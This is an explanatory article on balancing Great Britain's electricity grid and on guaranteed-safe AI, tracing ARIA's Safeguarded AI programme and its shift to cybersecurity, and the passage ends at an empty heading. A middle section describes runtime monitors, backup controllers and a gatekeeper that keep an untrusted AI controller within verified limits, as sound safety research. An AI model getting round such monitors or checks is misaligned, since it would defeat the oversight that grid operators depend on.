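# Electricity grid balancing as a first target for guaranteed-safe AI

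## How a grid is kept in balance, and what it means to guarantee an AI system

Balancing an electricity grid means keeping generation equal to demand from moment to moment while every line and transformer stays within its limits. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) does this for the transmission grid from a control room staffed around the clock. Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal from AI safety research to let an AI system act only where a separate checker has verified that its actions meet a stated safety specification in a mathematical model of the world. Its proponents named grid balancing as one of the first places to try it.

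### Frequency, voltage and the two kinds of power

A transmission grid stores almost no electricity, so generators must supply what customers draw at the moment they draw it. Most large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with the alternating current. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency of the current falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. The British grid runs at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, the operator must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of that value, and in normal conditions it aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on the network, so operators can tell from a single measurement whether supply matches demand across the whole country.

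Voltage, the "push" that moves charge through a conductor, has no single value across the grid. Transmission lines work at up to 400,000 volts and homes at about 230. Voltage also varies from place to place within the transmission grid. NESO's *What is voltage?* gives the example of northern England being at 403,000 volts while the south-east is at 399,000. Operators therefore have to manage voltage locally, using reactive power.

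Alternating current carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as heating, lighting and turning motors. Reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr), passes back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and does no net work, but the equipment still needs capacity to carry it. *Introduction to Voltage Management*, a guide from NESO's predecessor, compares it to the froth on a beer, which the glass has to hold even though the drinker only wants the liquid. Because the two kinds of power are a quarter of a cycle out of step, the total capacity needed is √(P² + Q²), where P is active power and Q is reactive power. A load of 80 MW and 60 MVAr therefore needs 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of capacity.

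Injecting reactive power at a point raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The effect fades quickly with distance. *Introduction to Voltage Management* (2021) gives the example of a site that needs 260 MVAr of absorption overnight to return its voltage to nominal. Achieving this with equipment at a neighbouring point takes 500 MVAr. At a more distant point it takes 812.5 MVAr and lowers the voltage there below nominal. An operator short of reactive power can therefore rarely buy it at the other end of the country, as is often possible with active power.

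Engineers represent the network as a set of buses, the points (usually substations) where lines, generators and loads meet. A simple example has three buses, A, B and C, with a line between each pair. There is a cheap generator at A, a more expensive one at B and a town at C. Each line has a limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. If the line from A to C is at its limit, the operator has to turn the generator at A down and the one at B up, even though A is cheaper. Operators make such adjustments daily on the national grid. NESO's *What is thermal constraint management and why is it important?* explains that NESO pays generators to change their output when equipment would otherwise overload. The control room monitors groups of lines rather than each one alone. It limits the total flow across the boundary of a congested area and enforces those limits in real time, as NESO's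 *Future of the Electricity National Control Centre* (2020) describes.

Reserve is spare capacity that the control room can call on when something fails or a forecast is wrong. It may come from a generator, a battery or a customer willing to use less. Consumers ultimately pay for holding it. According to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, the present rule is to hold enough to cover the largest single infeed to the system at the time.

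### From inertia to unit commitment

When a large power station trips, or disconnects without warning, the rotors of the remaining machines immediately and automatically give up some of their kinetic energy to cover the gap. This inertia makes frequency fall gradually rather than all at once. The control room cannot add inertia after the event, so it must make sure beforehand that enough heavy machines are turning. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through power electronics and contribute no inertia of this kind, though suitable controls can imitate it.

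Automatic response comes next, within seconds. Batteries and other fast units measure frequency themselves and change their output without waiting for an instruction. Dynamic Containment, a service that NESO launched in 2020, acts within half a second. The energy company EDF has published a second-by-second account of a large loss. Thirty seconds after the trip, a service triggered automatically when frequency passed 49.7 Hz starts to deliver its 200 MW. About five seconds later, frequency begins to recover as Quick Reserve batteries increase their output towards 300 MW on NESO's instruction. At 50 seconds, they supply 400 MW and frequency is 49.86 Hz.

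The importance of such services became clear in 2025, when three power station units failed at once and the system withstood the loss. NESO judges in its *Operability Strategy Report* (2026) that the same fault would probably have caused a major fall in frequency, or even cut off customers, before it had the new services and before tens of thousands of small generators changed their protection settings. NESO is assessing its own measures and estimating what would have happened without them, but the order of events in EDF's account makes its judgement plausible.

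On a scale of minutes, people take over from automatic systems. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) distinguishes response, which starts automatically, from reserve, which a control room operator dispatches manually. Over roughly the next half hour, the control room replaces the fast services with slower ones so that the fast ones are ready for another fault. NESO now buys reserve at several speeds, and the slowest product, Slow Reserve, went live on 31 March 2026.

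Generators' and suppliers' plans become final one hour before delivery. NESO then adjusts them by accepting bids (to generate less or consume more) and offers (to generate more or consume less), choosing the cheapest that meet the need. Most of this dispatch has nothing to do with faults. Operators use live measurements of frequency and of the power stations on the transmission grid, and a minute-by-minute demand forecast that accounts for the weather and for people boiling kettles during football finals.

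Control room staff do not directly see the generation embedded in local networks, such as rooftop solar. It appears only as a reduction in demand, which forecasters have to estimate. The reduction is large. In the summer of 2025, transmission demand fell to a record low of 12,912 MW, lower than during the Covid-19 lockdowns, and NESO names embedded generation and storage as a cause.

Unit commitment, the decision about which power stations to switch on, is made hours to days ahead because a large thermal station can take hours to start. Some system operators make this decision centrally. In Great Britain, the stations' owners mostly make it themselves, based on the electricity they have sold, and NESO has few chances to intervene early. According to conference slides from ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, NESO takes most of its actions shortly before delivery. There are exceptions,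 such as when NESO brings a station online out of price order because an area needs its reactive power.

Decisions on slower timescales determine what is available on faster ones. An operator who turns off a gas power station to reduce the load on a power line also loses the station's inertia and its control of local voltage, and NESO reports that acting on one problem often makes another worse. An AI system that chose dispatch instructions would have to respect all of these limits at once, including those that would matter only in the seconds after a fault.

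### The definition and its three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. Their Definition 3.1 attaches a condition to each component:

- The specification encodes the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
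- The verifier provides a quantitative assurance that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that an estimate converges on the right answer with more computation.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it overestimates them.

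An appendix states this formally. The AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what follows. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permissible set. For a grid, ψ might be the probability that no line exceeds its limit in the next half hour. The verifier might show that this probability lies between 0.9995 and 1, and the permissible set might be everything above 0.999.

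The world model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities can't be estimated reliably. A forecaster may be sure that a wind farm will produce between 400 and 600 MW but have no good basis for saying how likely each value in that range is. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

For grid balancing, the obvious world model is the set of power flow equations, which relate voltages and line flows to generation and demand. Without such a model, a checker can examine only the AI system's output. For instance, it can determine whether an instruction is within a generator's range, but not whether it will overload a line in the next county.

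A safety specification for the same task could require frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and every line to stay within its limit, even after the loss of any one element (the N-1 rule). Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no upper bound, because it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. Spending as little as possible is therefore a proper aim for dispatch but could not be its safety specification. Their scale of specifications runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans might want). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and grid security rules seem to fit that description.

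The verifier could be a program that takes a proposed set of instructions, computes the worst line flows they could cause under the model, and compares them with the limits. Running the AI system through a thousand simulated days would not give the same assurance, because the system may still fail on a day that nobody simulated. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, strong guarantees begin only at level 8, where the verifier can quantify what it has left uncovered.

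### Certificates

A verifier can check a proof without having to find it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme thesis for the UK research funding agency ARIA, relies on an older idea from computer science, the certifying algorithm. Such an algorithm returns its answer with a certificate, which is enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm that the answer is right. Whoever produced the certificate may be unreliable or even hostile, since a false certificate fails the check.

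Unit commitment shows why a solution can be much harder to find than to check. With 100 power stations, each on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations for a single hour, or about 10³⁰. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but the search can still be hard. Given one combination and the output of each station, we can check whether it meets demand within the stations' limits using simple additions and comparisons.

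A safety guarantee has to cover every possible future, so it needs a different kind of certificate. Consider a toy model, with invented numbers, in which a controller shrinks the frequency's deviation from 50 Hz to 0.8 of its value each second, and a disturbance then shifts it by at most 0.03 Hz in either direction. Suppose we want to prove that a grid starting within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz always stays within that range. Simulation cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of disturbances. The certificate is the band of deviations from −0.2 to +0.2 Hz. The worst case starts at the edge of the band, and one second later the deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.19 Hz, which is still inside. Every second that begins inside the band therefore also ends inside it, whatever the sequence of disturbances.

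With a single variable, anyone can guess the band, but a model of a real grid may have thousands of variables, and a region with the same property may be very hard to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 rewrite of the ARIA thesis, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. She accepts that a closed-form proof of stability may be unattainable, and proposes that AI do the searching by training a second network to serve as the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only the checker. That holds for proofs written out step by step, but when the certificate is a neural network, the checker must still establish a property of that network over a whole region of states. This takes less computation than the search but may still take a lot.

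### A proof about the model

Every type of certificate proves something about the model, and the proof applies to the grid only as far as the model is accurate. If the real disturbance in the toy example can reach 0.05 Hz instead of 0.03 Hz, the next value from the edge of the band can be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.21 Hz. This is outside the band, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and each step is a half-hour dispatch period, this lower bound is 99.5 per cent over a day of 48 steps, but only about 17 per cent over a year of 17,520 steps. Keeping it at 99 per cent over a year would require an ε of no more than about one in 1.7 million.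 The actual probability of safety may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident. The greater difficulty is justifying any value of ε. If the model contains a wrong protection setting for some generator, it will be wrong in every period until somebody notices the error.

The authors reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, but it doesn't make any guarantee stronger. The authors also concede that even a perfect model of the physics would not be enough, because the outcome depends on initial conditions that have to be measured. For a grid, those include which circuit breakers are open and how much solar power is flowing behind meters that the control room cannot read.

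### Main controller, monitor and backup

When assumptions are explicit, a machine can check them while the system runs. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers their combined behaviour. The main controller is the capable AI system, and nobody has to understand how it works. The monitor tests each proposed action against the model and the specification just before it takes effect, and compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions. If either test fails, the backup takes over. Dalrymple wants a backup that performs less well in ordinary conditions but has stronger guarantees over a wider range of conditions.

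In the toy example, the controller with the proven band can serve as the backup to an untrusted main controller. Each second, the monitor calculates the worst deviation that the main controller's proposal could cause, and allows the proposal only if that deviation is within 0.2 Hz. Otherwise the backup acts, and from anywhere inside the band it keeps the deviation to at most 0.19 Hz. If the model is right, frequency therefore stays within the band whatever the main controller proposes. The monitor has to step in before the deviation passes 0.2 Hz, because the proof for the backup doesn't apply beyond that point.

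The AI system needs a backup that can take over from it, because simply switching it off would not be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller cannot safely stop working in the middle of a journey. A car can at least pull over, but a grid has no similar way to stop safely. For dispatch, the natural backup would be the software and operators that do the job today, as long as the operators stay in practice and the backup can take over in time. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the system for a limited period and renewing the approval at the end of it, so that each verification has to cover less time.

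The time available to check an AI system's decisions depends on which stage of balancing it handles. A monitor could spend many minutes checking unit commitment, and perhaps a minute or so checking dispatch. A controller that provides fast response must act within half a second, so most of the proof would have to be finished before the controller starts operating. Inertia acts immediately, so a monitor can protect it only hours in advance, by rejecting any schedule that would leave too few machines spinning.

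## The case for starting with the grid, and what became of it

Grid balancing entered AI safety research as a proposed demonstration. In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate an AI system that performs better than existing operations and is more robust, in at least one narrow domain. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds, and his examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating mobile phone signals.

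He wanted the demonstration to influence how the world develops AI. He argued that if researchers could show that systems with quantitative guarantees were feasible and profitable, the main players in AI might agree to use their most powerful models only inside such systems. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he estimated that this would require the research to take less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems to deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A working grid controller would have been evidence on both points.

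### Seven criteria

ARIA's August 2024 call for proposals listed seven properties that an application would probably need to be ready for an early demonstration. Energy came first among the candidate areas, but ARIA did not score any area against the criteria, so the argument for the grid has to be made one criterion at a time.

Scalability means that the same problem exists in many sizes, so researchers can begin with an easy version and work up. Grids fit this well because a network of three buses obeys the same equations as one of several thousand, and an engineer can add lines and generators one by one. But the difficulty can grow much faster than the network, as it does in unit commitment.

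The science must also be known in principle. ARIA wanted problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts or, less preferably, because they take a lot of computation. It warned against areas that lack a scientific consensus or are difficult to measure in enough detail. The physics of electrical circuits has been settled for more than a century, but measurement is a weak point because control room operators cannot directly see the solar panels and batteries on local networks.

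A third requirement is predictability, meaning that small errors in the starting data do not cause large errors in the result. In ordinary conditions, a small error in measured demand leads to a small error in the calculated line flows. But operators would most want a guarantee near a stability limit, where a tiny difference can decide whether the grid recovers from a fault or collapses.

ARIA looked for areas where people need to trust a system before they will use it, and where unreliability keeps AI out. Blackouts are costly, which makes grid operators cautious. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by the research group PSAL Oxford about its project on small devices such as electric cars and heat pumps, attributes the slow adoption of one kind of learned control to its lack of safety guarantees. Operators may also hold back for reasons that a proof would not remove, such as old computer systems or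 unclear liability.

Applicants needed data without systematic bias, a reason to expect no such bias from language models, or a plan for dealing with it. Voltages and line flows are physical measurements, so they carry no social prejudice. However, operating records reflect cautious people's choices, so they contain few examples of the grid running close to its limits.

The potential value had to reach billions of pounds. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) puts the annual cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion. Saving 5 per cent of that through better decisions would be worth £150 million a year, or about £2.1 billion over 20 years at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. A 5 per cent saving may not be achievable, because part of the bill pays generators to work around overloaded lines, which software cannot enlarge.

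Finally, there should be an existing method to compare the new one with. System operators already dispatch the grid every day and know what it costs, so comparing costs would be fairly easy. But large blackouts are so rare that years of operation might not reveal which method was safer.

The grid's main advantage over the other candidates is that its physics can be described by the power flow equations. Supply chains also come in many sizes, involve large sums and have existing methods to beat, but no equivalent equations describe how a supplier will behave in a shortage. The case is weakest on measurement and on behaviour near the grid's limits, both of which concern how well the model matches the grid.

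### The energy tasks

The call gave five examples of work in energy:

- Dispatching power in real time to balance supply and demand and respond to disturbances, which storage and renewable generation make more complex.
- Monitoring and stabilising the grid's phase, the timing of the alternating current at each point in its cycle. If distant generators drift too far apart in phase, they can no longer run in step.
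- Forecasting demand as a range of probabilities, over various periods.
- Keeping models of the network up to date, for instance when households install solar panels.
- Planning extra transmission capacity over the long term.

These tasks differ in what a guarantee would mean. For dispatch and phase stability, an AI system would choose actions, and a verifier could check their consequences in a model. For demand forecasting, developers can show that actual demand fell within the predicted ranges as often as it should have, but this is statistical evidence that may no longer hold if people change how they use electricity. Every proof about dispatch depends on an up-to-date network model, so an AI system that updated the model incorrectly could undermine the guarantee even if it never sent instructions to a power station. Planning leaves far more time for checking than the other tasks, but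 a plan has to hold up for decades, and nobody can put firm bounds on demand over that period.

### Dalrymple's case against relying on tests

Dalrymple published his essay in June 2025, weeks after the blackout in Spain and Portugal and before investigators had established its causes. He argues that safety is the main obstacle to using AI on the grid, since AI models are quickly becoming more capable. He says operators keep wide margins partly because they don't know precisely how close they are to a blackout, and that these margins waste renewable energy. A proven limit could let them run the grid closer to its true capacity.

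Some of the benefits he describes do not depend on proof. For example, he suggests that AI could monitor transformers for signs of ageing, such as degraded oil and worn insulation. This software only advises engineers, and a false alarm leads to an unneeded inspection. The argument for guarantees applies mainly where an AI system would act by itself, for instance when deciding whether to charge or discharge batteries.

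He makes three criticisms of current safety methods, which rely on testing models, trying to provoke bad behaviour from them and monitoring them in use.

One argument is that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. Engineers might test a grid controller against equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still miss the case where a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. The argument is sound for any system with many interacting parts, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

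Another problem is that fixes tend to be patches, which can cause new failures. Suppose tests show that an AI system wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, and engineers respond with a rule against shutdowns above a certain level of demand. The rule could then block an emergency shutdown that the plant needs. Formal verification has a clear advantage here because a verifier can find the conflict before anyone deploys the change, but only if the specification also requires a damaged plant to shut down.

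Dalrymple's remaining criticism, that tests cannot provide quantitative guarantees, is slightly overstated, because tests can support very weak ones. If a system has a probability p of failing on any given day, the chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A thousand simulated days without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence that the daily risk is below 0.3 per cent, or roughly one failure a year. Dalrymple mentions the nuclear industry, where standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. Showing this by the same method would take about 30,000 simulated years without a failure, and the simulator would have to produce rare events as often as they occur in the real world.

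A proof avoids this counting problem, but only for events that the world model includes. Dalrymple gives the example of a cyberattack that disables several substations at once, which the test designers had not anticipated. If the world model's designers had not anticipated it either, the proof would not cover it.

Two of his examples of safety requirements that experts might turn into mathematics are never letting voltage fall below a set level and always keeping a set number of minutes of backup power. The backup requirement is easy to write down. For a town that uses 80 megawatts, 30 minutes of backup means storing at least 40 megawatt-hours and being able to deliver 80 megawatts. The voltage requirement is harder. When a line short-circuits, nearby voltage collapses until protective equipment disconnects the fault, so every short circuit would violate an absolute minimum. A usable rule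 has to specify how far voltage may fall, where and for how long.

Dalrymple says that any guarantee of this kind holds only if the real setting stays consistent with the mathematical model and operators continuously monitor that it does. Monitoring would catch a line that carries more power than the model predicts. It would be less useful against an error that has no effect until a fault occurs, such as a wrong protection setting at a wind farm, because measurements and predictions would agree until then.

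### Can anyone specify safety in the real world?

A more general objection to the whole approach is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis names this as a claim the programme would have to overturn.

The objection is strong for general-purpose AI. If a chatbot advises a million people about their health, money and families, its specification would need to define harm across all of those subjects, and the world model would have to predict what each person did with the advice. Nobody has such a model, and a proof about a simplified one would offer little assurance that the chatbot wouldn't harm real people.

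The reply is to begin with a bounded domain. In the three-bus example, an AI system that handles dispatch sets two numbers, the outputs of the generators at A and B. The main concerns are whether supply meets demand and whether three line flows stay within their limits, and known equations relate both to the generator outputs. Dalrymple's essay therefore proposes narrow applications with guarantees for a particular setting, such as one power grid.

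No domain is completely closed, however. The 2024 thesis gives the example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes the pattern of electricity demand. One way to deal with this is to connect a model of the epidemic to the model of the grid, and Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that would make such connections possible. A simpler way, which needs no model of the epidemic, is to treat demand as a range. If the town at C might use anything from 60 to 100 MW, a guarantee that holds over the whole range also covers a lockdown that keeps demand within it. But the operator must then be ready for 100 MW even on days when 70 would do. Somebody also has to choose the range, and a verifier can't prove that this judgement about the world is correct.

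This reply is a convincing reason to start with the grid, but it gives much less reason to think the method will extend to open-ended uses of AI. Dalrymple needed it to extend, because he described the "gatekeeper", ARIA's name for the system that checks an AI agent and keeps it within agreed limits, as potentially a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications. Success on the grid would have supported that claim for other engineered systems with well-understood physics, but it would barely have weakened the objection for chatbots.

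### The pilots

ARIA planned to test the applications in two phases. Phase 1 had £5.4 million for about ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months. Phase 2 would have given two to four teams, each working in a different area, a further £8.2 million (£8.4 million elsewhere in the same call) to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

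Phase 1 was preparatory. Teams were to find out what customers needed, collect data or simulators, write models and specifications by hand, and design ways to evaluate controllers. They were also to produce increasingly difficult test problems for the researchers building ARIA's general tools. The applications teams would get those tools only in Phase 2. Even a successful pilot would therefore not have shown whether an AI system with a guarantee could balance a real grid.

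The Oxford project, SAGEflex, ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. ARIA also funded energy research at Exeter. Two University of Exeter job advertisements, *Postdoctoral Research Associate* (2024) and *Graduate Research Assistant* (2025), describe work under Dawei Qiu and Zhong Fan on safe and scalable AI tools to support decisions in energy systems. The first is for two 15-month posts starting in January 2025, and the second is for a post ending in June 2026. Neither mentions the Safeguarded AI programme, though the subject and dates fit Phase 1.

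ARIA's programme page describes only one Phase 1 team in detail, and that team works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications. The page does not assess the energy projects.

### The change of course

ARIA first changed the programme's machine-learning work. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop AI that could build models, find proofs and train controllers. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities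 to arrive without ARIA's money, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple's new choice for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. The aim was now to protect infrastructure such as power grids from intruders, rather than to help run the grid. Grid equipment increasingly communicates over the internet instead of dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people.

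Early in 2026, ARIA announced that it would not go ahead with the Phase 2 call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical equipment or processes. It let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity the initial focus. She still names grid balancing among the areas where AI with quantitative guarantees could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Her appendix lists dispatch, forecasting, grid modelling and transmission planning. She expects to move towards AI with such guarantees as the tools mature. The £18 million for machine learning went to those tools. ARIA issued its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 and has since announced eight projects that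 share £22 million. It had planned about £13.6 million for both phases of the original applications work.

### ARIA's reasons

ARIA's stated reasons for the change all concern AI and the world's response to it. AI had progressed faster than expected, and cybersecurity had become more urgent. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach now looks less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

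ARIA had also hoped the applications would demonstrate a safer way for companies to release AI, in which customers receive narrow, verified systems instead of general access through a chat interface. This assumed that developers might keep high-risk models from the public, and ARIA says events have proved that assumption false. The grid demonstration therefore lost much of its strategic purpose, though system operators still have their own interest in reliable automation.

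Faster progress in AI is a good reason not to fund capabilities that will arrive anyway. But better AI for writing models and finding proofs should also make work on the grid easier, so faster progress is not in itself a reason to abandon that work. Dalrymple's remark that information technology has much faster feedback loops is more relevant to the choice of target. A team can change a firewall and test it within days, while a grid operator may need years to approve a new control system. If time is short, this counts against starting with the grid, although it does not affect whether a guarantee for the grid is possible.

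ARIA has published no finding that the grid was unsuitable. It cancelled Phase 2 while pilots were still running, so it cannot have based the decision on their final results. The decision is not evidence that the grid was suitable either. ARIA had planned to compare the pilots in early 2026 and choose the best areas for further funding, but it gave up that comparison when it cancelled the call.

The new cybersecurity projects will not fill this gap. In 2024, ARIA deliberately left verified software out of the applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It also noted that software needs only a simplified form of the method, in which the world model is implicit in the specification. Engineers can read every line of a firewall's code, but they have to estimate the state of a grid from measurements. If the projects succeed, they will show that AI can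 produce useful proofs at scale, but they will provide little evidence on whether anyone can model a physical system well enough to make such proofs trustworthy.

Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, and the first pilots alone took 12 to 15 months, so a grid project that started in 2027 would probably need other funding before a control room could use it.

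## Scheduling and dispatch in Great Britain's control room

ARIA's change of course did not change the task of scheduling and dispatch. Software already does part of this work, and some optimisers can prove how close their answer is to the best one. An AI system would therefore have to improve on existing software as well as on human judgement.

### Unit commitment as a mixed-integer program

An operator that schedules a whole grid centrally usually treats unit commitment as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value. For station i in period t, let uᵢₜ be 1 if the station is on and 0 if it is off, let sᵢₜ be 1 if it starts up in that period, and let pᵢₜ be its output. The program minimises the sum, over all stations and periods, of

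Fᵢuᵢₜ + Sᵢsᵢₜ + cᵢpᵢₜ

where Fᵢ is the fixed cost of running for one period, Sᵢ is the cost of a start and cᵢ is the cost of each unit of output. The plan must satisfy several constraints in every period:

- Supply equals demand: Σᵢ pᵢₜ = Dₜ.
- A station that is on produces between its minimum Lᵢ and its maximum Uᵢ, and a station that is off produces nothing: Lᵢuᵢₜ ≤ pᵢₜ ≤ Uᵢuᵢₜ.
- Output changes no faster than the ramp rate Rᵢ allows: |pᵢₜ − pᵢ,ₜ₋₁| ≤ Rᵢ, with separate limits for starting and stopping.
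- A station that was off and is now on counts as having started: sᵢₜ ≥ uᵢₜ − uᵢ,ₜ₋₁.
- After a start, the station stays on for at least Mᵢ periods: uᵢₖ ≥ sᵢₜ for every period k from t to t + Mᵢ − 1.
- The running stations keep at least Hₜ of spare capacity as reserve: Σᵢ (Uᵢuᵢₜ − pᵢₜ) ≥ Hₜ.

A full version also limits the flow on each line, which takes a model of the network.

The on/off variables are what make the problem hard. If stations could be partly on, it would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. Branch-and-bound, the standard method, takes advantage of this. Consider a single hour in which demand is 120 MW and there are three stations, with invented costs and no charge for starting:

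| Station | Minimum (MW) | Maximum (MW) | Fixed cost per hour | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | £1,000 | £50 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | £2,000 | £50 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | none | £90 |

The solver first relaxes the problem by allowing stations to be partly on. At full output, station 1 then costs £60 per MWh including its fixed cost, and station 2 costs £70. The cheapest plan takes 100 MW from station 1 and 20 MW from station 2, which is one-fifth on, at a total of £7,400. A station can't actually be one-fifth on, but no real plan can cost less than £7,400, because the relaxed problem allows every real plan and some impossible ones.

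Next, the solver splits the problem into two cases. With station 2 off, it finds a workable plan that takes 100 MW from station 1 and 20 MW from station 3, for £7,800. With station 2 on, even the relaxed cost is £8,200, so the solver can discard every plan that uses station 2 without checking each one. The £7,800 plan is therefore the cheapest.

If the solver had found the £7,800 plan but stopped before the split, its best lower bound would still have been £7,400. The difference, £400 or 5.1 per cent of the plan's cost, is the optimality gap. On large problems, operators often stop the solver once the gap is small enough.

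The need for reserve can change which stations should run. Suppose the operator also needs 40 MW of reserve. Stations 1 and 3 have a combined capacity of 150 MW and are producing 120 MW, so they have only 30 MW to spare. The cheapest option is now to run stations 1 and 2, which costs £9,000.

### What the gap certifies

An optimality gap is a certificate of the kind that guaranteed-safe AI relies on. To prove the £7,400 bound, the solver only needs to supply a price of £70 per MWh. If a buyer paid that price for all 120 MW, the total would be £8,400. Station 1 could make a profit of at most £1,000 and the other two could make none, so the stations' costs must be at least £7,400. For a longer search, the checker needs one such calculation for each branch that the solver discarded. Commercial solvers normally report only the gap and use rounded arithmetic, so a strict checker would need them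 to export more.

However, the gap only shows how close the plan is to the lowest possible cost. To find out whether the plan is safe in the model, the checker has to test the plan's numbers against the constraints. A plan with a gap of 5 per cent can be safe, and even an optimal plan may be dangerous if the reserve requirement is too low.

### How the balancing mechanism works

Great Britain does not solve this problem centrally. The energy consultant Woodhouse (2026) explains in *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* that NESO buys reserve and other services separately rather than optimising energy and reserve together. It then changes the market's plans through the balancing mechanism, which runs from one hour before delivery to real time.

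Each participating unit sends NESO a physical notification, which states its planned output. A gas station that has sold 300 MW for the half-hour from 18:00 would notify 300 MW. It also submits prices for deviating from that plan, such as an offer to produce more at £90 per MWh and a bid to produce less at £50. It declares its technical limits too, such as its ramp rate and how long it must run before it can shut down.

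The control room changes the plan by sending an instruction, formally called a bid-offer acceptance. If it accepts 50 MW of the offer, the station moves to 350 MW and NESO pays it £2,250 for the half-hour. If it accepts 50 MW of the bid, the station drops to 250 MW and pays NESO £1,250, since it keeps the income from its original sale and burns less gas. Wind farms save no fuel by stopping and may lose subsidies, so their bid prices are often negative, meaning NESO pays them to produce less. In March 2026, when NESO curtailed a lot of wind, the average bid price was −£7.99 per MWh. In July, with less wind among the accepted bids, it was £16.56.

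An instruction may be an energy action or a system action. Energy actions correct a mismatch between national supply and demand, so in principle the megawatts can come from anywhere. System actions address a specific network problem, such as an overloaded line or a shortage of inertia, so the unit's location or type matters. To relieve a congested boundary, the control room accepts bids on one side and offers on the other, leaving total supply unchanged. At July's average prices, moving one megawatt-hour of production this way would have cost about £157.

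Control room staff still do much of the scheduling and dispatch by hand. According to NESO, they schedule manually from a day or more before delivery until four hours before, to make sure there is enough spare capacity throughout the day. After that, an algorithm suggests a target output for the system, and in the last hour staff issue instructions to meet it.

### What balancing costs

Balancing cost £3,093 million in the financial year 2025–26, excluding winter contingency costs, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). This was slightly above the £2,936 million that NESO's benchmark predicted from wholesale prices and wind output. Monthly costs ranged from £152 million in April 2025 to £373 million in March 2026. For 2024–25, pv magazine reported a total of £2.7 billion, including £1.7 billion to keep power flows within the network's thermal limits.

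The split between energy and network costs limits what better dispatch could save. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) puts total balancing costs for that month at £302 million, of which only £80.9 million was unrelated to network constraints. An AI system that only chose better among energy offers could affect at most about a quarter of the total. To reduce the rest, it would have to find cheaper ways of staying within the network's limits, which is harder to do and to check.

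### Measuring skipped offers

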